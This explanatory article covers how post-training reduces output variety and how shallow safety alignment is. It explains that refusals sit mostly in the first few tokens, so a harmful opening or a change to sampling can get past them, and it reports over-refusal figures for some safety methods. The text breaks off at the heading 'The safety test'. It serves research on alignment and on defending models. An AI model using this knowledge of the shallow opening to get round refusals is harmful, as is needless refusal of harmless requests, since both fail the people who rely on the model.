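# How changes to weights or token probabilities affect the safety training of language models

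## What post-training adds and removes, and three places to change it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer, more questions, or the rest of a forum thread. Post-training then turns the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

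Post-training also makes a model's answers less varied, as *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found by comparing aligned models with the base models they came from. An aligned model asked for a short story twenty times tends to repeat the same few plots. This is a problem for people who want fiction, brainstorming or synthetic survey data, and they have devised various ways to restore the variety. All of these methods change the behaviour of a model that its developer also trained to refuse some requests, and only measurement can show whether it still refuses them.

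### From logits to words

At each step the network computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T=2$ they are closer together, at about 51%, 31% and 19%, and at $T=0.5$ the top token gets 87%. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not the ranking of the tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the top token.

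Most systems also discard the least probable tokens before they sample. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. The system then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. It adds the sampled token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, and an early token affects all the later ones.

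### What supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO do

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic post-training pipeline, which starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write or collect good answers to prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is much smaller and more selective.

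Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. The fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers, people mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers while charging it for moving away from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

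The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when the two agree. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a complete answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model, the reference, gave to that answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the answer's reward. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by differentiating the objective with respect to the probability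 of one answer and setting the result to zero. The log of the new probability then equals the log of the old one plus $r/\beta$ plus a constant.

When β is small, even slight differences in reward change the probabilities a lot. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used β = 0.1 in its safety training. At that value, suppose the reference declines a harmful request 30% of the time, and refusing earns one point more reward than complying. The odds of refusal grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the model refuses more than 99.9% of the time. Now suppose the reference finds two stories equally likely, but raters slightly favour the more familiar one, by 0.2 points. The familiar story then gets 88% of the probability the two share. As β shrinks towards zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, only the highest-reward answers among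 those the reference supports remain.

If the reference gave every answer the same probability, the optimum would be exactly a softmax with rewards as logits and β as temperature. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and the language-model literature largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Raising the sampling temperature only partly undoes RLHF. Dividing the logits by a larger $T$ weakens the tilt towards reward, but it also weakens, by the same factor, what the reference had learned about which words make sense together.

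Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that an answer's reward equals β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can train directly on pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

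In the formula, "old probability" usually means the probability under the supervised fine-tuned model, not the raw pretrained one, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ already includes the narrowing that supervised fine-tuning causes. Real pipelines also depart from the theory, so the formula is best read as describing the direction in which preference training pushes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also covers rejection sampling and distillation, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3, an open model family, has no KL penalty.

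### Three places to intervene

A language model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Someone who wants more varied answers can change the prompt, the decoding (how tokens are chosen from $p_\theta$), or the weights. Asking for five stories at once instead of one changes the prompt. Setting a new temperature, using a new truncation rule, or mixing two models' probabilities changes the decoding. Further training, merging (building one model from the weights of several), and quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits) change the weights.

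Prompt changes and decoding changes work differently, though people often call both "inference-time" methods because neither needs training. A prompt change gives the model a different input but leaves the trained function from text to probabilities intact, so safety tests that covered such inputs still apply. A decoding change keeps the weights fixed but draws tokens from a different distribution, which no stage of post-training optimised and the developer may never have tested.

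A decoding change can also make a model safer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, used one to add refusals. They paired Llama-2-13B-chat with a smaller model of 1.1 billion parameters, which they had trained to break off harmful answers, and sampled each token from a combination of the two models' distributions. When the models agreed on few tokens, which happened more often on harmful requests, the method gave the smaller model more weight. Using one fixed rule to combine the distributions for every prompt either added too little safety or removed much of the larger model's ability in mathematics.

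The phrase "the safety of the base model" is ambiguous because papers use "base" in two ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a model fresh from pretraining, while *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) uses "base model" for an aligned chat model before the paper's own method is applied. With Google's Gemma-7B, Qi and colleagues judged 85.4% of the pretrained model's answers to harmful requests to be harmful, against 2.1% for the aligned version. A model with a rate of 40% would therefore be much safer than the pretrained model but much less safe than the aligned one. From here on, a change "preserves safety" only if the resulting model is as safe as the aligned model it started from.

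### Measuring variety and safety

Measures of variety compare several answers to one prompt. Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. It scores each answer against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means repetitive wording. Embedding distance measures differences in content. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the measure is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. A third approach groups answers with the same meaning and counts the groups, but the count depends on how similar two answers must be to share a group. The Vendi score, which Karouzos and colleagues use, needs no such cutoff. It computes an effective number of different answers from the similarities between all pairs. It equals 1 when all the answers are identical and reaches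 the number of answers when none resembles another.

A study's conclusion about diversity can depend heavily on which of these measures it reports. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. From the base model to the final reasoning model, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12 and the effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On creative writing, however, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more similar in content even though their wording became more varied, so a study that measured only wording would have reported a gain in diversity.

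Some of the variety lost in post-training isn't worth restoring, because it consists of different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues kept only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

Researchers commonly use three measures of safety. The refusal rate is the share of a specified set of prompts that the model declines to answer. The harmfulness rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge, usually another language model, finds the answer harmful. Qi and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 judge answers to 330 harmful instructions. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process, that the model declines because they resemble harmful ones.

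A refusal rate on its own can mislead, partly because it depends on how refusals are counted. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot". This method misses polite refusals that use other words, and it can count a response as a refusal when the model apologises and then complies. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used four classifiers and, where they needed a yes-or-no label, counted a refusal only when at least three agreed.

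Incoherent text causes a worse problem, because it is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. If a decoding change makes a model produce word salad, a judge will rate almost none of its answers harmful, and anyone who treats "not harmful" as "refused" will conclude that the model refuses almost everything. Counting refusal keywords will suggest that it refuses nothing. Neither figure shows that the model has stopped producing coherent answers, so a safety figure for a changed model needs a measure of answer quality beside it.

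A safety evaluation also needs to report over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless questions. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. One method, SafePath, cut harmful answers on a standard benchmark from 37.3% to 2.6% but raised over-refusal from 5.2% to 74.8%. A model that refuses about three in four of the test's harmless questions is hardly safer in a way that matters to its users. Ri and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. The safety methods they tested on reasoning models mostly reduced harmful answers but increased refusals of harmless questions.

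### Shallow alignment

Where in an answer does safety training act? Qi and colleagues put this question to the open models of the time, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each of which came in a pretrained and an aligned version. They took the 330 harmful instructions, obtained a harmful answer to each from another model, and fed every answer to both versions one token at a time. At each position $k$ they computed

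$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the part of the answer before position $k$. The result is a profile of how far post-training moved the next-token probabilities at each point. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Deep into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted much as its pretrained ancestor did. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment.

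The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A companion experiment gave the pretrained model such an opening and let it continue. The pretrained model's harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. Pretraining had already taught it how a text continues after a refusal, so it lacked only the opening.

The shortcut works because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. Ordinary training data give little reason to shrink the second, because they contain no example answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces harmful continuations, so the reward model has few to penalise.

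In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) have since offered a theory of why safety training is shallow, meaning that the model learns mostly from the opening tokens of a refusal. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the next words with confidence, so they contribute little to the training gradient. The proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability rose sharply after the first positions but settled nearer one half, which they consider high for open-ended text. These results support a strong tendency towards shallow training but do not show that it is inevitable.

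If alignment is shallow, any method of restoring variety should affect safety most when it changes the opening of an answer. A sampling rule that allows an unusual first word could bypass the refusal, but the same rule should have little effect two hundred tokens into a refusal. Fine-tuning that shifts the first few tokens should reduce safety more than fine-tuning that shifts later ones. Qi and colleagues tested the underlying idea by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The divergence at later tokens rose, and it became much harder to make the model give harmful answers, including by changing its sampling settings.

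These models date from 2023 and early 2024. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested later ones, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss. The models almost always refused at the start of an answer, but mostly stopped refusing once a harmful answer was under way. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing further into the answer, then mostly stopped too. When the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn again in mid-answer, well-aligned models usually went back to refusing. The models could still recognise harm, but they didn't use that ability during ordinary generation.

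Reasoning models seem to have two points to protect, the start of their thinking and the start of their answer. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four such models at the first token of their thinking. It distinguished eventual refusals from eventual compliance with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The word the model wrote at that point predicted almost nothing. In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues forced a single safety-related word into the first position, and harmful answers fell from 37% to under 5% in one model and from 49% to 20% in another, which suggests that the outcome is not fixed before the first word appears. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) documents some other reasoning models in which the signal for refusal survives most of the thinking and drops at the very end, just before the answer.

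How deep safety training goes also depends on the training method. Kumar and colleagues started from versions of three models (8 to 9 billion parameters) with the refusals removed, then trained them with DPO on pairs sorted from easy to hard. The effect reached beyond the first few tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports a divergence from the starting model that stays high throughout the answer. A large divergence shows that training changed the text, but part of that change may have nothing to do with refusal. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a system that assesses a conversation before it commits to a decision, the trained model without the safety alignment also diverged from the base model from the first token to the last, because both trained versions write in a different format.

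Alignment also reduces variety most at the start of an answer. Yang, Li and Holtzman estimated the number of plausible next tokens at each step as the exponential of the average entropy. Across whole answers, alignment cut that number by a factor of two to five. At the first positions it could fall from about 12 to 1.2, leaving the model practically one way to begin. When they gave base models a few opening words in the style of an aligned model, the continuations became less varied too, much as starting a pretrained model's answer with "I cannot" had made it refuse.

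## Whether refusal and reduced variety come from the same training

The formula for the optimum of preference training suggests that refusal and reduced variety are separate effects, although both show most strongly in the first few tokens of an answer. Two small calculations show why. If they were a single effect, nobody could restore variety without giving up some refusal.

### Three jokes and a harmful request

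Suppose a base model, asked for a joke, tells one of three, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all three earn the same reward $r$. Training multiplies each probability by the same factor, $e^{r/\beta}$, which then cancels:

$$\pi^*(\text{first joke}) = \frac{0.5\,e^{r/\beta}}{0.5\,e^{r/\beta}+0.3\,e^{r/\beta}+0.2\,e^{r/\beta}} = 0.5$$

The other two jokes keep their 0.3 and 0.2 in the same way, however small β is.

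Before training, the same model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time. The reward for refusing is one point higher than for complying, and β is again 0.2. The odds of refusal start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and training multiplies them by $e^{1/0.2} = e^5$, about 148. The new odds are about 37 to 1, so the model refuses about 97% of the time. The same training, with the same β, has made refusal nearly certain and left the jokes exactly as varied as before, so in principle a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without losing variety in its other responses.

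The first calculation depends on equal rewards, but real reward models seldom score three jokes equally. If the most common joke scores 0.2 points higher than the other two, its share rises from 50% to 73%, and with a one-point lead it rises to 99%. Such a gap can have causes unrelated to harm. One is typicality bias, which is raters' liking for familiar text. Another, according to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), is a slight majority in its favor among the people who compare the answers.

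Equal rewards also cannot restore variety that the reference model has lost, because they preserve its proportions. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) propose adding reward to good answers to which the reference model gives low probability. In the example, 0.18 extra points for the rarest joke and 0.10 for the middle one would make all three equally probable. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer set how often each perspective should appear on prompts where several are reasonable. They proved that the best policy under this constraint changes only how frequent the perspectives are. Answers within each perspective keep their usual RLHF proportions, and prompts without a target keep the ordinary RLHF optimum. In theory, a developer could use this method to make a model's opinions more varied and leave its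 refusals at 97%. The first trial of the method rewarded one cultural value while balancing another, and did not involve refusals.

Undoing the training afterwards is riskier. Raising β from 0.2 to 1 weakens the effect of reward on every prompt. With the 0.2-point reward gap between jokes, the common joke's share falls from 73% to 55%, close to where it began, but refusal falls from 97% to about 40%. A method that moves a model back towards its reference on every prompt will reduce both sameness and refusals, even if the two came from unrelated rewards.

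The formula also treats each prompt separately, as though training on one had no effect on the others. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so the effect of one kind of training on responses to other prompts has to be measured.

### Where in post-training the variety goes

Variety can fall without any safety training. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and content. The RLHF relied only on raters' choices of the better summary, so training to refuse cannot explain the drop.

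Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. Variety fell further, so changing β may not affect a real training run as the formula predicts. Another early study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguished variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers and found that supervised and reward-based training affected the two differently.

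Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety in more detail, using 13 saved versions (checkpoints) of Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. They tested them on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and programming to stories and contested questions. They measured variety with embedding distance, the Vendi score, a measure of varied wording, and a classifier that judges whether two answers contradict each other. The Think models reason before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, while six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

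| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. Instruct's supervised data came from a broader set of sources, and DPO accounted for more of its loss of variety. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62% of its variety, and it recovered a median of 40% of that loss. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase the variety of a model's answers as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that the direction depends on the model and the data.

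Karouzos and colleagues link the different patterns to the data, in particular to the small number of models that wrote Think's examples. Their comparison cannot isolate that cause, because the two datasets differ in other ways and the two supervised stages had different starting points. Both lines ended with a little over a third of their original variety, so the data seem to affect when variety disappears more than how much remains.

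The other possible cause was the answer format, since a model that always reasons first might settle on one conclusion before it starts to answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models skip their reasoning. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32%, depending on the task, but the final answers stayed about as similar to each other as before. Stories became slightly more varied, but the gain was small compared with the loss from post-training. The loss of variety is therefore mostly in the weights.

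As with the three jokes, many different texts can satisfy a formatting instruction equally well, and the RL-Zero model trained on such instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety. The RL-Zero models trained on whether their programs passed tests kept 88%. The RL-Zero models were also much less accurate than Think, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93%.

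None of the 15 tasks measures refusal, and no two checkpoints differ only in their safety data. So the tracing can show the stage at which variety fell, but not how much of the fall, if any, came from teaching the model to refuse.

### Models without their refusals

A more direct test is to remove an aligned model's refusals and see whether variety returns. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, which studied whether language models can stand in for survey respondents. They used a 2024 election survey from Taiwan. For each respondent, a model received some background and the person's answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. The variance ratio is the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real ones, so a value below 1 means that the predicted answers vary less than the real ones.

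Without refusals, the ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 in Google's Gemma 3 and from 0.84 to 0.76 in Qwen3.5.

Removing refusal behaviour raised one of the three ratios and lowered the other two. This is enough to reject a general rule that refusal behaviour narrows a model's answers, because under that rule all three should have risen. Three models are too few to show which direction is more common, and the comparison does not explain why the models differ.

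Even the rise in gpt-oss's ratio may not reflect recovered variety, because its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.2%, and wrong predictions can widen a distribution as easily as realistic ones. The ratio also averages over questions with very different scores. With its refusals intact, gpt-oss scored 0.32 on a question about strong leaders and 1.24 on one about Taiwan's independence. Some narrowness comes from the task itself, because anyone who predicts from limited information tends to guess near the average. A conventional statistical model that Ku and colleagues trained on the survey scored 0.72.

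The study also measured variety across respondents, each with a different prompt, whereas fiction writers are bothered by a lack of variety among repeated answers to the same prompt. Removing a model's refusals may leave other effects of safety training in the weights, so the result is not the same as a model that never had safety training.

### The argument that safety needs sameness

Another view is that refusal and reduced variety are connected because safety itself requires consistency. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks by whether varied output is welcome, and treats variation as a fault in safety tasks. A model should refuse a dangerous request however the user paraphrases or translates it, and a company's chatbot should not answer the same question differently each time. Training for one goal also changes a model's behaviour on everything else, so Dhingra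 argues that making models safer can make them less creative.

The first part of this argument is right about the decision to refuse, but it does not extend to the wording. If $H(x)$ is the set of harmful answers to a request $x$, safety asks that

$$\sum_{y \in H(x)} \pi(y\mid x) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The condition leaves open how the model spreads the remaining probability over safe answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how wide that choice is. For an experiment on safety training, it paired one set of harmful requests with four sets of safe replies. The narrowest repeated a single sentence of refusal for every request, and the widest used ten styles, including witty, poetic and technical ones.

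Current models often refuse in nearly identical words. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Safe responses written for the particular request did not converge on one fixed text. The paper also raises the possibility that stock refusals are brittle, because a model learns them easily and later fine-tuning can easily overwrite them.

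Convergence on harmful requests does not imply convergence on harmless ones. Dhingra gives the example of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A good answer is consistent about dangerous doses and offers a range of treatments, so a single reply can call for both consistency and variety. Dhingra also reports that many researchers blame the loss of creative variety on safety-driven post-training, and cites Kirk and colleagues among others. But Kirk and colleagues measured the loss in summaries of Reddit posts.

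The second part of the argument, about side effects, has more evidence. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) found that safety datasets pair varied prompts with very repetitive refusals, and that models fine-tuned on them tended to refuse harmless questions too, so the sameness spread beyond harmful requests. However, the repetition is in the data, and developers can write more varied refusals.

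Measurements of models' internal states provide weaker evidence. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put small models through several training stages and measured how many dimensions their internal states effectively used, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one sequence, safety training lowered the figure from 0.63 to 0.58. Earlier mathematics training had lowered it by the same amount, from 0.71 to 0.66, so the effect is not specific to safety training. The figure also does not measure how varied the model's text is.

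Rios-Sialer (2026) accepts in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that alignment deliberately makes behaviour more uniform, but denies that reduced variety guarantees safety. The essay cites emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes even an aligned model misbehave much more broadly.

A post-trained model can keep giving the same view without refusing to give another. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always towards one side of a cultural value such as individualism. The models came to favour that side even on topics that were not in the training, and gradually stopped taking the other side when told to. Only a small share of these failures were refusals. In most, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the view it was supposed to take.

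Further training of Llama-3.1 on that identification task alone raised its ability to take either side from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its default view. So a model can regain some variety without losing the defaults it learned in post-training. However, the default in this experiment was an opinion about everyday choices, and the experiment did not test whether a trained refusal would survive equally well.

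## Verbalized Sampling, a change to the prompt alone

An aligned model asked for a joke about coffee in five separate conversations may give the same joke every time, but if asked for five jokes in one message, it gives five different ones. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turned this into a method for restoring variety. The method needs no access to a model's weights or logits, so it also works on commercial models available only through a chat window or a programming interface.

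### How the method works

The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each. In the standard version, the model returns them as JSON. Each entry contains the text of an answer and a number between 0 and 1, which the prompt describes as the answer's estimated probability "relative to the full distribution". The model writes this number as ordinary text, without any calculation from the logits, and it may differ from the actual probability that the model would produce that answer.

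The user can read all five answers or have a program draw one. In simulated conversations, where each turn needs a single reply, Zhang and colleagues drew one answer either in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances for each. In their coffee example, the stated probabilities are 0.15, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06, which add up to only 0.47 because the rest belongs to jokes the model did not list. A weighted draw therefore has to rescale them to add up to 1, which gives the most likely joke a 32% chance and the least likely 13%.

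One variant has the model reason before it writes the list, and another collects the answers over several turns of a conversation. The prompt can also require every answer to have a probability below a ceiling, such as 0.10. Lower ceilings generally produced more varied poems, stories and jokes.

### Typicality bias

Why would a model that knows many jokes keep telling one? Zhang and colleagues blame the people who compare answers for preference training. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this taste into their judgements, the reward model learns it too. The proposed reward has three parts:

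$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is. The second term stands for familiarity, measured by how probable the answer is under a base model, and α is the weight that raters give it. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum of preference training produces a factor $\exp(\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\beta)$, which is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ raised to the power α/β. The noise cancels, leaving

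$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their shares. The three jokes start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.2 as before. If α is also 0.2, then γ is 2 and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is 0.8, then γ is 5 and the most common joke gets 92%. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

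Zhang and colleagues checked whether raters have this taste using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

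This is decent evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence about how much variety it removes. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 cannot be substituted directly into the expression for γ. Also, one of the four further datasets contains GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

### Why asking for a list might escape it

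Suppose post-training has collapsed a model so completely that it always gives the most typical response to a prompt. It answers "tell me a joke" with the same joke every time, but it answers "tell me five jokes" with a list of five different jokes. Drawing one at random from that list gives each joke a 20% chance. If the prompt also asks for the probability of each joke, the draw can be weighted so that common jokes come up more often than rare ones, as they would from the base model.

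Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this argument. A collapsed model returns the mode when asked for one answer, gives at best a uniform distribution over the entries when asked for a list, and can reproduce the base model's distribution exactly when asked for a list with probabilities. The last result shows only what the format can express, because the proof assumes that the list contains every possible answer with the right probability. It doesn't show that a real model will state the right probabilities or find the rare answers. If each stated probability is off by at most some small amount, the resulting distribution is off by no more than that.

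Zhang and colleagues tested this on a question with a known set of answers, "Name a US state". As a stand-in for the base model's distribution, they counted how often each state appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. Claude 4 Sonnet, asked directly 500 times, answered California about 95% of the time, and its distribution had a KL divergence of 16.2 from the web counts. The divergence was 0.44 for a uniform list of all the states and 0.12 for the probabilities that the model stated. So the model could state a distribution close to the web counts, even though its direct answers didn't follow that distribution. Fifty states are a much easier case than all possible short stories, though, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

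### How much variety it restores

The main tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. Variety was measured by embedding distance, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. Compared with direct prompting, standard Verbalized Sampling raised variety from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes, which is an increase of 1.6 to 2.1 times. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The standard version lowered writing quality somewhat, mostly in the smaller models.

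One experiment tested Verbalized Sampling on the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The base model scored 45.4% for variety on the poem task. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30% throughout post-training. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety, while direct prompting kept less than a quarter. Much of the variety that seems to disappear in post-training is therefore still in the weights, and a different prompt can recover it.

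The same figures show that raters' typicality bias could explain at most 10 of the 34.6 points lost under direct prompting. The other 24.6 were lost during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had trained on any preference data. Karouzos and colleagues also traced much of the loss in Olmo 3 to supervised fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how much the probabilities contribute. Zhang and colleagues tested a plain list prompt, which asks for five answers without probabilities. It reached 18.3% for poems, 29.6% for stories and 58.8% for jokes, so listing alone accounted for between 59% and 89% of the full method's gain. On 40 questions with many correct answers, direct prompting found 10% of the correct answers, the plain list 64% and Verbalized Sampling 67%. The probabilities made more difference when people rated how dissimilar pairs of outputs were. On a four-point scale, stories scored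 2.74 with direct prompting, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with the full method.

Two later studies found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a prompt asking for every answer the model could think of with one that also asked for probabilities. They scored each set of answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, divided by the highest total possible for a set of that size. For sets of 50 answers to open-ended prompts, asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's score from 11.0% to 8.7% and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 10.0% to 9.2%. When the instruction was in the system prompt, closer to the original wording, asking for probabilities made almost no difference. They concluded that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as asking for many answers, or worse.

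In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. Plain lists often beat every earlier method they tried. They suspect their results differ from the original study's because they tuned the number of answers per list and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, where earlier work had collected about 8 to 32.

Liu and colleagues found that answer quality falls as a list goes on. With models picked at random, asking for all the answers at once raised the number of distinct answers from about 14 to 28 out of 50, but lowered their average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. The JSON format may also reduce variety. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used requests such as "Name a color" and found less variety when the answer had to fit a structured format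 than in plain chat.

The prompt also does not recover everything that post-training suppressed. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested the Verbalized Sampling prompt on ordinary aligned models and on versions with some layers restored to their pretrained weights. The restored versions gave more varied answers in all three model families.

### The safety test

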